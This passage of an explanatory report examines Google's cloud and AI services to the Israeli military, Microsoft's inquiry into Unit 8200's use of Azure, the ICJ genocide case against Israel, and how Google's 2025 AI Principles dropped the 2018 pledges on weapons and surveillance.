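Google did not deny that it had received and answered the request. "We answered a general use question, as we would for any customer," its spokesperson told the Post, adding that staff gave standard help desk information and no further technical assistance. The internal tests described in the documents could be seen as further assistance, but they may have been routine, since support staff often reproduce a fault to diagnose it.

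Google's main defence was that the account behind the request had "less than a couple hundred dollars of monthly spend on AI products", which the spokesperson said made "any meaningful usage of AI impossible".

The Post supplied figures for a rough check. According to Google's documentation, its Cloud Video Intelligence service tracks objects in video free for the first 1,000 minutes and charges 15 cents a minute after that. At that rate, $200 buys 1,333 minutes. With the free minutes, a customer could process 2,333 minutes in a month, or nearly 39 hours of video. The total would be about 28 hours for $100 and almost 17 hours for the free minutes alone. If the free minutes do not renew each month, $200 would buy about 22 hours in later months.

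A single camera filming around the clock would produce 39 hours of video in less than two days. If the prices were comparable, this account could not have paid for routine surveillance by a fleet of drones, but it could have paid for the analysis of more than 450 five-minute clips a month. That is enough for a trial or for occasional use on selected footage. Google's "impossible" is too strong, unless "meaningful" refers only to large-scale use.

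The calculation has a serious weakness because it uses the price of a different product. The request was about Gemini, and Google generally charges for Gemini by how much material the model takes in and produces. Depending on the version and settings, the $200 might have bought far more or far less video than the calculation suggests. Google's figure also covered all the account's AI spending, so Gemini may have been only part of it.

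The figure is also weak evidence of the army's total use, because Google was describing one account, apparently used by a contractor's employee, and the IDF may have many others. The documents from 2023 describe the ministry as urgently wanting more AI capacity, which would be strange if its needs came to a couple of hundred dollars a month.

### No documented link to an operation

The IDF internally developed Habsora, the Israeli AI system that has attracted the most attention in this war. It uses hundreds of algorithms to analyse data such as intercepted communications and satellite images, and produces coordinates of potential targets. According to the Post's earlier investigation, it gave commanders thousands of targets in Gaza, and some commanders doubted its accuracy. The Post could not establish whether building or running Habsora involved commercial cloud services.

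Reporters have documented the Israeli military's use of products from Google's competitors in more detail. An Associated Press investigation, later summarised by Fortune, found that the military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after 7 October. The investigation reported that the military used Microsoft's Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. Documents the Guardian published in November 2026 about facial recognition of Palestinians concern Amazon. Nobody has published an equivalent account for Google that names a military unit, a body of data and a purpose.

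That gap could mean that the IDF uses Google less for such work, or that nobody has leaked the papers. Armies keep such uses secret, and the reported Nimbus terms limit what Google itself can see. The Vertex requests and the Gemini support request justify the flyer's phrase "military AI" if it covers general-purpose technology supplied to an army, but not if it means AI built for fighting. Even the support request concerned a standard model that a customer was trying to use on military footage.

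### What Microsoft found when it investigated

Microsoft faced a similar accusation over its contracts with the Israeli military, and first looked into it in response to employees' concerns. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that its cloud or AI had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Defense Ministry had broken its terms of service.

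Microsoft admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what happened on the ministry's government cloud, which other providers supply. It did not name those providers, but the description fits Nimbus.

Less than three months later, the Guardian and its partners published their report on the intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing millions of the calls a day on Azure. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* says leaked Microsoft documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, seven weeks after the Guardian's report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025),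 told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit in the ministry.

The investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the customer's files, which Microsoft regards as private. Those records showed how much storage the ministry was consuming in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. Microsoft told the ministry which subscriptions it was disabling and gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that they had used the services within the rules.

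So a cloud supplier can learn a lot from its own records, but it needs to know where to look. Microsoft's first review also drew on internal documents and found nothing wrong. The second tested a precise allegation, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not reach itself. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) also reported concern among senior people at Microsoft that some employees of its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open about what they knew of Unit 8200's activities. A supplier's assurance that it has found no misuse is therefore weak evidence unless the supplier also explains how thoroughly it looked.

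The cut-off was narrow, and Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation. It also may not have stopped the surveillance. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the IDF responded to the newspaper. If the data did move, that would support a Google employee's 2023 warning that the military would go to a competitor.

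Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the factual findings unchanged and committed the company to stricter checks before national security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply, and closer oversight of staff with security clearances in some countries. The company had also opened a channel through which employees can report concerns about the use of its technology, including anonymously. In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal for an assessment of how well Microsoft's human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

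The point about security clearances also applies to Google, because it planned a "Classified Team" for Nimbus. Some of the people who know most about how the military used Google's services might not be allowed to tell managers abroad.

Google has announced no inquiry like Microsoft's. *Google and Amazon*, an article from EFF, argues that the Microsoft case gave both companies another reason to investigate and publish their findings, and that waiting for definitive proof is "willful blindness". If the leaked Nimbus terms are genuine, Google has less freedom than Microsoft had to cut off service, because the terms forbid it.

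A ban on cutting off a customer does not stop Google from checking its own records, though. Google evidently looked up one account's AI spending to answer the Post, and it could presumably do the same for the Defense Ministry and the IDF as a whole. Google has not published that total, which would be a much better guide to the scale of military use than the bill of one CloudEx employee.

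## Who has accused Israeli forces of genocide, and who rejects the charge?

The engineer's flyer described the Israeli forces that Google supplies as "committing genocide". No court has ruled that they are. By the time he lost his job in autumn 2025, several human rights groups had concluded that Israel was committing genocide, and a UN inquiry reached the same conclusion that September. Israel and the United States reject the charge. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, has a case on the question but is unlikely to hear the main arguments before 2029.

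### Why intent is the hard part

The legal definition comes from the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948), a treaty in force since 1951. Genocide means committing any of five acts with intent "to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such":

- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
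- deliberately inflicting living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, in whole or in part
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group
- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group

In a war as destructive as the one in Gaza, it is not hard to show that an army has killed members of a group, but it is difficult to show why. An army that kills civilians recklessly, or even deliberately, may be committing war crimes without intending to destroy the group they belong to. The Standard's *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal intent to destroy* sets out the dominant legal reading, under which the intent must be to destroy the group physically or biologically, and driving people off their land is not enough by itself.

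Governments rarely announce such an intent, so judges usually have to infer it from what the forces did. The ICJ's test is whether genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference. In a 2015 case between Croatia and Serbia, the court looked at the scale, nature and gravity of the acts and at whether the forces had singled out the group, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. If another aim, such as defeating an armed enemy, could reasonably explain the conduct, the accusation is likely to fail.

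Until November 2026, the International Court of Justice had never found a state responsible for committing genocide. Amos (2026), in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD*, recalls the court's two earlier judgments. In 2007 it held that Serbia had failed to prevent the Srebrenica massacre but had not itself committed genocide, and in 2015 it found no genocide by either Croatia or Serbia.

### The court's interim orders

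South Africa brought its case against Israel on 29 December 2023. Because such cases take years, it also asked for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect the rights at stake until the judgment.

According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 26 January 2024* (2024), the judges considered in this first order that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed were "plausible", including the right of Palestinians in Gaza to protection from genocide. They also saw a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights. The judges were deciding whether there were rights to protect, not whether Israel had violated them, though people sometimes take the order to mean that the court found genocide itself plausible.

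The judges based the order on reports of 25,700 deaths, the displacement of about 1.7 million people, and shortages of food, water and medical care. They also cited statements by senior Israeli officials, including the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, and the president, Isaac Herzog. The court ordered Israel to do everything in its power to prevent genocidal acts, ensure its forces committed none, punish incitement, let in aid and preserve evidence. It did not order an immediate suspension of the military operation, which South Africa had also requested.

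In a second order, on 28 March, the judges told Israel to do whatever was necessary to get basic aid to Gaza's population, according to the Philippine News Agency's *UN court orders Israel to halt military operations in Rafah*. The third, on 24 May, concerned Rafah, a city in southern Gaza where more than a million displaced people had taken shelter. The judges voted thirteen to two to order Israel to halt its offensive there, and any other action, "which may inflict" conditions of life that could physically destroy the Palestinian group in Gaza. The International Court of Justice's *The Court reaffirms its previous provisional measures and indicates new measures* (2024) gives the full wording, which is ambiguous because the order could cover the whole offensive or only military action that would create such conditions. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde and Aharon Barak, the judge Israel had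 appointed for the case, voted against.

The orders are good evidence that the court saw a grave risk. They support a warning that Google might be supplying forces that could commit genocide, but the flyer stated as fact that those forces were committing it.

### Who had reached a conclusion by September 2025

Other bodies did not wait for the court. The main ones are below, with the legal weight of what they decided.

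| Date | Body | Conclusion | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Amnesty International | Israel is committing genocide | Opinion of a human rights group |
| December 2024 | Human Rights Watch | Israel is responsible for "acts of genocide" by depriving Gaza of water | Opinion of a human rights group |
| July 2025 | B'Tselem and Physicians for Human Rights Israel | Israel is committing genocide | Opinions of two Israeli human rights groups |
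| August 2025 | International Association of Genocide Scholars | Israel's conduct meets the legal definition | Resolution of an academic association; most members did not vote |
| September 2025 | UN Commission of Inquiry | Israel has committed genocide | Finding of an official inquiry, not binding |

The Commission of Inquiry's report has the most official standing of these. On 16 September, the United Nations (2025) announced that the Commission, after a two-year investigation of events since 7 October 2023, had concluded that Israeli authorities and forces had committed four of the five acts of genocide listed in the Convention, all except the transfer of children. According to Reuters' *UN inquiry finds top Israeli officials incited genocide in Gaza* (2025), the Commission cited the scale of the killing, the blocking of aid, forced displacement and the destruction of a fertility clinic.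 The clinic's destruction is relevant to the act of preventing births. As evidence of intent, the Commission relied on statements by Israeli leaders and the pattern of the forces' conduct.

News reports often shorten this to "the UN says", which overstates its authority. The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states, appoints the commissioners, who are not UN staff (UN News, 2025). The head of the Commission, Navi Pillay, is a former international judge but was not acting as one. The commissioners' standard of proof was "reasonable grounds" to conclude that the acts had taken place, according to the BBC's *Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, UN commission of inquiry says*. A court would need stronger proof to hold a state responsible.

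The report may have come too late to influence the flyers, which the engineer gave out before he lost his job that autumn. He could have read the court's three orders and the human rights groups' reports by then. His statement went further than any court had, but well-known organisations had already published the same conclusion.

### The UN expert who named Google's parent company

Most of these documents are about Israel's conduct, not its suppliers. The main exception was *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, a mid-2025 report by Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. Special rapporteurs are independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, and companies and governments are free to reject their conclusions.

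Albanese wrote that the "repression of Palestinians has become progressively automated" as companies supplied Israel with drones, AI targeting systems, cloud computing, data analysis and biometric databases, Computer Weekly reported. She called on technology firms to stop working in Israel and the occupied territories immediately. She argued that Alphabet, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir would have withdrawn "long ago" if they had properly checked how their business affected human rights. Google hired a consultancy to make such a check before it signed the Nimbus contract, but did not follow its advice to keep AI tools from the Israeli military.

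Her case against Alphabet rests largely on Project Nimbus. The report says Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon give Israel almost government-wide access to their cloud and AI products. It also says Microsoft's Azure and the Nimbus suppliers provided extra capacity when the military's own cloud became overloaded in October 2023. This suggests the military may have depended on commercial suppliers during the war, but it does not connect Google's AI to a particular attack. The report also discusses several companies together, and its evidence about Microsoft or Palantir should not be counted against Google.

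Israel's mission in Geneva dismissed the report as legally groundless and an abuse of Albanese's office. Google co-founder Sergey Brin responded to a staff discussion of the report on an internal forum. He wrote that using the term genocide about Gaza was deeply offensive to many Jewish people, and called the UN "transparently antisemitic", the Washington Post reported in July 2025. He did not address the report's account of what Google supplied to the Israeli military, which was the part Google was best placed to correct.

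The exchange took place a few months at most before the engineer's departure. It is not publicly known whether he took part, but the exchange shows that Google staff were already arguing about the word "genocide", which was central to his flyer, and that one of the company's most powerful figures had strong views on it.

### Israel's reasons and its allies' positions

Israel has denied the charge since before the case began. In December 2023 its foreign ministry called the accusation "morally repugnant" and "wholly unfounded" in fact and law, according to the court's January summary. Burke (2025) reported in *Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, UN commission says* that Israel called the Commission of Inquiry's report "false and fabricated" and accused the commissioners of being Hamas proxies.

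Israel's legal argument is mainly about intent. It says it is fighting Hamas in self-defence after the attack of 7 October 2023, when gunmen from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and seized 251 hostages. It also points to its efforts to reduce civilian casualties. *Israel should be concerned by the ICJ's genocide ruling on Myanmar* (Chabin, 2026) lists warnings before attacks, evacuation orders, humanitarian zones and the vaccination of Palestinian children. Vaccinating children is hard to reconcile with an intent to destroy their people, so this evidence deserves weight. It is less decisive if other policies were making the same population's survival impossible, as South Africa alleges. In its Rafah order, the ICJ was "not convinced" that the evacuations and related measures were enough to protect civilians, although it was assessing the danger they faced rather than Israel's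 intent.

South Africa answers that self-defence cannot justify genocide. The South African Presidency makes this point in *Presidency notes ICJ order of 21 May 2026* (2026) without conceding that Israel's war was lawful self-defence. Israel can accept this principle and still argue that its war aims explain its conduct better than an intent to destroy Palestinians does.

The US government has taken Israel's side in the case. It filed a declaration with the court calling the allegation false and arguing that there is no evidence of the required intent, according to Particle.news' *Israel Files ICJ Counter-Memorial as U.S. Intervenes in South Africa’s Genocide Case* (2026). The British government was more cautious, neither endorsing the charge nor finding it false. In September 2025 it said it had not concluded that Israel was acting with genocidal intent, and its long-standing view was that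 the courts should decide.

Scholars disagree too. The historians Norman Goda and Jeffrey Herf argued in 2025 that the term is wrong for Gaza because Israel's target is Hamas, which fights from among civilians. Their disagreement with the genocide scholars' association is largely about the purpose of the killing, so a higher or lower death toll would not settle it.

### The case after the engineer left

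Israel filed its written defence on 12 March 2026. It called the case a "fabricated and politicized blood libel", according to JNS's *Israel rejects South Africa’s ‘blood libel’ genocide case*, and disputed the court's jurisdiction. South Africa complained that the objection came more than a year late. It must now answer both the objection and the defence.

On 21 May 2026 the court gave South Africa until 22 November 2027 to reply and Israel until 22 May 2029 to respond to that reply. JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa's genocide case* reported that Israel had argued this second round of written arguments was unnecessary. In September 2026, Frykberg's *Gaza genocide* reported that South Africa had made a further submission to the court. By the end of November 2026, the court had not scheduled hearings on whether genocide took place.

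The most important legal change came on 19 November 2026, when the ICJ ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2016 and 2017. Myanmar, like Israel, had said its army was fighting insurgents. The judges found that its forces had killed about 10,000 people, raped women on a large scale and burned villages, and that more than 700,000 people had fled.

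Yuval Shany, an Israeli professor of international law, thinks the Myanmar judgment helps South Africa. He told Reuters that the court kept the "only reasonable inference" test but considered a wider range of evidence, including the history of persecution and how systematic the acts were (The Straits Times, *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel*, 2026). Marieke de Hoon of the University of Amsterdam said the court had also rejected the argument that a military objective rules out genocidal intent. That weakens Israel's main defence but does not remove it. De Hoon noted that the judges relied on acts that military aims alone could not explain, such as sexual violence and attacks on children. South Africa would still have to prove that Israeli forces committed such acts and that genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference.

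The two wars also differ. According to Chabin, the Rohingya militia attacked with fewer than 100 firearms, while Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters. Israel can therefore argue that much more of the destruction had a military purpose. But the reported death toll in Gaza is far higher, at more than 74,000. That figure comes from the Hamas-run health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters.

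The court also adopted conclusions from UN fact-finding reports on Myanmar, which suggests that the Commission of Inquiry's report on Gaza could carry weight when the court hears the case against Israel. Andrew Tucker of Thinc, a think tank funded by pro-Israeli groups, objects that investigators compiled the Myanmar reports without access to the country, and says the judgment lowers the threshold for proving intent. Cohen and Shany (2026) warn in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In *After Myanmar*, Mann (2026) considers the legal case against Israel considerably stronger but thinks political pressures may make the judges more cautious when they decide it.

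In 2025 the engineer could not have relied on the Myanmar judgment, as the ICJ had not yet held any state responsible for committing genocide. On the current timetable, the employment tribunal will probably have to decide his claim before it knows whether the ICJ agrees with the genocide accusation in his flyer.

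## What did Google promise in 2018, and what did it remove in 2025?

The engineer's complaint about the AI Principles, unlike the charge of genocide, concerns an undisputed event. In June 2018 Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy, including weapons and some surveillance. On 4 February 2025 it replaced its principles with a text that has no such list. People disagree about how much the list prevented and whether the new text serves the same purpose.

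### The drone contract behind the pledge

Google made the pledge after months of staff protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage. The military used the analysis to help choose targets, according to Fortune (2026). Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the partnership. Dozens resigned the following month.

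Google then decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June, within days of the company confirming this, Pichai published the AI Principles. The protesters had written in their open letter that "Google should not be in the business of war", a demand that would rule out most sales to an army. Pichai promised only that Google would not develop AI for use in weapons. In the same post, Google said it would continue to work with governments and the military "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

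Google's 2018 pledge never prohibited military use, but an employee who remembered only the headlines could easily have thought that Google had given up military work. Some journalists later made the same mistake. When Google removed the pledge, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) said the deleted section had "prohibited military use".

### The older promise to DeepMind

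DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a broader promise when Google bought the laboratory in 2014, four years before Maven became a scandal. TIME reported in August 2024 that the laboratory's leaders had secured a commitment that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. In April 2025, the magazine's correspondent told Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, that Hassabis had signed a contract barring Google from using the technology for military purposes (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Hassabis did not dispute this or describe the terms.

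The magazine's two accounts of the 2014 condition differ on whether it covered surveillance, and neither quotes the contract. But both describe a ban on all military use, so by either account the condition went further than the 2018 pledge.

It is not publicly known when or how the condition stopped applying. TIME's account suggests that it weakened gradually as DeepMind lost its independence. DeepMind's leaders had hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their work, but the board met only once, and the AI Principles soon replaced it. DeepMind's bid for more autonomy failed in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI team, Google Brain. By 2024 Google was selling cloud software that included DeepMind's technology to governments and militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense.

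For DeepMind's staff, the 2025 change was the second time that limits on the use of their work had been loosened. The first change replaced a reported ban on military use with a ban on weapons and certain other applications.

### The two texts side by side

The 2018 principles consisted of seven objectives, such as being "socially beneficial" and avoiding unfair bias, and the list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". The 2025 edition of Google's *AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table sets each item on the old list beside the nearest equivalent in the new text.

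| Subject | What Google would not design or deploy under the 2018 pledge | Nearest wording in the 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm"; where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | Google develops AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
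| Weapons | Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | None |
| Surveillance | Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | None, apart from a general commitment to privacy and security |
| International law | Technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" user goals, social responsibility and the same legal principles |

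Google's test of weighing benefits against risks is almost unchanged, but it now covers much more. In 2018 it applied to the item on overall harm and to Google's work in general, while the other three items were outright refusals. Under the 2025 text, Google can defend any project by arguing that it would do more good than harm, which it could not do for weapons under the 2018 text.

### How much the old wording allowed

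The outright refusals had limits of their own, and most of them come from a few words.

The phrase "principal purpose" makes a technology's main function decisive. Injury is the principal purpose of a missile guidance system but not of a database, even if an army keeps a list of targets in it. The words "or implementation" seem to extend the rule to how a technology is built or used, so a harmless tool might fall under the ban if its main application were violent. Google did not define "implementation" in the principles, so readers could disagree about whether the weapons item covers some uses of general-purpose technology or only products built to hurt people.

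The surveillance pledge ruled out only surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Peter Asaro of the New School in New York, who had co-written a letter from academics against Google's military work, called the weapons pledge "really strong" but thought the surveillance pledge left too much wiggle room. "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked, as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. He pointed out that such norms differ widely around the world. Governments that intercept foreigners' phone calls usually defend the practice by saying that other governments do it too.

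The item on international law applied to a technology's purpose, so it had much the same gap as the weapons item. Software that stores photographs has no unlawful purpose, whatever a customer does with them.

There was also a question about who "deploys" a cloud product. If a customer rents a Google model and points it at drone video, Google could say that the customer deployed it. But one of the seven objectives partly closed that gap. In it Google undertook to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications" of technology that it made available to others, and named four things it would consider:

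- the main purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt the product to a harmful use
- whether the technology was unique or generally available
- the scale of its impact
- whether Google was supplying general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing something custom-built

Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but he did not say how anyone could hold Google to them, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted at the time. Google had also allowed for changes. The version of its *AI Principles* on its website in 2024 ended with the sentence "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

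Google's managers seem to have taken the pledge seriously at least once. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. That contract was for general cloud services of the kind Google later agreed to provide to Israel.

### What Google kept

Google kept the weighing of benefits and risks, as well as a reference to international law and human rights. In 2018 that reference described things Google would not build, whereas in 2025 it is one of the aims of Google's internal procedures. The same sentence also lists "user goals", which for a military customer may include winning a war. Google does not say which takes priority if they conflict.

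Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the change, uses firmer wording than the principles themselves. In it, Hassabis and James Manyika, the company's senior vice president for technology and society, wrote that Google would "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A company can hardly stay consistent with a law while knowingly helping others to break it. The principles use only the weaker phrase "align with".

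The distinction between general-purpose and custom technology also remains only in the post. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available technology. They did not say which way this would count, but presumably Google would scrutinize custom work more closely, since it would know what it was building and for whom. The other considerations from 2018, the scale of the impact and the ease of adapting a product to harmful use, are in neither document.

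The 2025 principles add a commitment to "due diligence", a term that the 2018 text did not use. They also promise monitoring without the 2018 qualifier, which limited monitoring after deployment to "appropriate cases". If Google takes these commitments seriously, it may have to find out more about how customers use its products than the 2018 text required. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that expert reviews "guided by our AI Principles" take place before AI launches, and describes monitoring for misuse of consumer products. A review before launch can catch a dangerous product, but it would not reveal how an army later uses a safe one.

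### The reasons Google gave

Hassabis and Manyika argued that since 2018 AI had grown from "a niche research topic in the lab" into a technology nearly as widespread as mobile phones. They said governments and international bodies, including the G7, had published common frameworks for using it safely, so companies no longer had to work everything out for themselves.

Their other argument was geopolitical. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They thought companies and governments that share those values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

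They did not mention that Google was dropping the pledge. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found from an archived copy that the list was still online on 30 January. A Google spokesperson declined to answer their questions about weapons and surveillance. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the blog post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google did add a note to Pichai's 2018 post saying that it had updated the principles, and left the original text below the note.

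Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, complained about this silence in a letter to Pichai that Markey's office (2025) published on 19 February. They asked why Google had removed the limits, and whether it was already developing or deploying anything that could count as a weapon. They also asked the company to promise to consult workers, experts and affected communities before developing AI that conflicted with the 2018 principles. That last request is close to what the engineer and the other petitioners wanted, since it would have given staff a say in work that the old rules excluded.

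The geopolitical argument is a reasonable case for working with democratic governments, including their armed forces. A company that refuses all weapons work also refuses to help a democracy shoot down incoming missiles, and many people who dislike war would think that was bad. But the argument explains why Google removed the weapons item much better than why it removed the surveillance item. If democracies should lead in AI because they respect human rights, it is hard to see why a company that supports them would need freedom to build surveillance that violates international norms.

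AFP noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, and that Trump had quickly rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety. The timing is consistent with Google wanting to please the new administration or win its defence contracts, but it does not prove either motive, and Google gave no such reason.

### How Hassabis defended it later

At a summit in Paris the week after the change, Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed" but that circumstances had. He said that powerful language models were now available from many companies and countries, and that Western democratic values were "under threat". He wanted Google to help where it was "uniquely suited", such as in defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI.

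The 2018 principles did not rule out those examples. Pichai had listed cybersecurity among the military work Google would continue, and defence against a biological attack does not obviously conflict with any item on the old list. Hassabis therefore gave reasons for Google to work on national security but did not explain why it needed to drop the pledge to do so.

He also said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, though he added that some countries were building them. He trusted Google to handle difficult cases because it had the right committees and "the right people actually in senior positions". This was a personal assurance from the head of DeepMind, and the principles he had just helped to rewrite do not ban such weapons.

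In April he put it more strongly. Asked whether he had compromised to pursue his life's goal of building human-level AI, he told Perrigo that he did not think so and that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

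He was right about the two elements he named, but his statement is wrong about the text as a whole, because Google had deleted its refusals to build weapons and surveillance that violates accepted norms. In the same answer he acknowledged that "we've updated things recently". He may have meant that the refusals were applications of a deeper principle, weighing benefits against harms, and that Google could revise them as the balance shifted. Many employees had understood the refusals as limits on that weighing.

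Hassabis also revived the distinction between general and custom work. He regards freely downloadable models as a commodity, since "the whole world can use it for anything", and suggested that Google should choose its custom projects carefully. The commodity argument makes sense for models that an army could download for free, but it is weaker for Google's best models. Hassabis conceded that the free ones were "maybe not quite as good", so an army that pays for Gemini may be doing so because it is better.

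### The objections from outside

Human rights and digital rights groups condemned the change within days. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International said it would let Google sell products for mass surveillance, software that generates targets, and drones for "semi-automated signature strikes", which are attacks on people whose behaviour fits a pattern even if nobody knows who they are. In Amnesty's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), he urged Google to restore its commitment and governments to pass binding rules.

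The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American digital rights group, objected mainly that the new text was vague. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), it called Google's talk of AI that supports national security "imprecise" and urged the company to honour its earlier promises.

*Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the most careful comparison of the wording. The centre called the old language on human rights clear and bold, and the new reference "almost meaningless". It accepted that Google wanted to stay competitive, but thought the company should justify the change and detail the safeguards that would keep it within human rights and humanitarian law. "Almost meaningless" is a little harsh, given the commitment to due diligence, but Google has not said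 what that involves when the customer is an army.

The centre also questioned whether current AI models are reliable enough for war, where armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants and avoid excessive harm to civilians. But a reference to international law cannot replace a ban on weapons, because the law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers. The 2018 pledge excluded weapons even for lawful wars, whereas a promise to respect international law leaves Google free to build weapons for lawful use.

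Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argues that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for law because a company can abandon them whenever it likes. It somewhat overstates what Google gave up by describing the old rule as covering AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, when Google had renounced only surveillance that violates accepted norms. Its most relevant point for the engineer's case is that, although it was unclear how far Google had ever followed the old principles, workers "were at least able to cite them" when they objected to a project.

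### Two requests under the old and new texts

The 2018 principles would have allowed Google to give a defence ministry general access to Google Cloud, including storage, office software and ready-made AI tools. None of these products has injury as its principal purpose, and Pichai had said that Google would continue military work other than weapons. TIME also noted in 2024 that the principles did not rule out military clients.

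The answer is less clear if Google learns what the ministry is doing. If the ministry mainly used the storage for an archive of intercepted phone calls, like the one Israel's Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's cloud, an employee could argue that the surveillance item applied. Google might reply that armies at war routinely intercept communications, or that the ministry, not Google, had deployed the system. If the ministry mainly used the AI tools to pick bombing targets, the employee would have a good argument under the weapons item because it includes the word "implementation". In both cases someone at Google would have to know about the use, and the company's own staff had warned before the Nimbus deal that Google would see very little of how its services were used.

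The 2025 text barely changes the outcome for general cloud access. Google would ask whether the benefits of serving the ministry substantially outweigh the risks, and would probably decide that they do when the customer is an ally. An employee who objected could no longer cite a rule on surveillance or weapons, but could ask what due diligence Google had done on a customer whose work it could not see.

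The pledge's text is unclear on whether Google could help the ministry make one of its models better at recognising soldiers in drone video. A user with an IDF email address made a support request of this kind in July 2024. The task also closely resembles Project Maven, which led Google to write the pledge, so anyone who knew that history might expect the pledge to forbid it.

Software that recognises soldiers might "directly facilitate" injury if an army used it to decide whom to shoot, but an army could also use it to find its own wounded or keep track of an exercise. The surveillance item is no easier to apply, because watching enemy troops from the air is a normal part of war, but using the same software to track a whole civilian population would be much harder to defend. The objective on making technology available favours caution, since a tool that finds soldiers is easy to adapt to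 attacking them. Google could answer that it was supplying a standard model and ordinary customer support, which was roughly its defence when the Washington Post asked about the real request.

A careful reviewer applying the 2018 text would therefore have asked what the customer wanted the video for before helping, and would have had strong grounds to refuse if the answer was target selection. If Google had built a custom system to find soldiers and pass their positions to a weapon, the text would clearly have ruled it out, because the system's principal purpose would have been to facilitate injury.

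The new text changes that last case most. The 2025 principles do not exclude even custom targeting software. Google would weigh its benefits and risks, set up human oversight and check that its use was consistent with international law, which permits attacks on soldiers. Google might still refuse, but its principles would no longer require it to. For help with a standard model, the new text settles the old uncertainty largely in the customer's favour, since Google no longer has to decide whether the work "directly facilitates" injury.

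### Why the removal did not open the door to Israel

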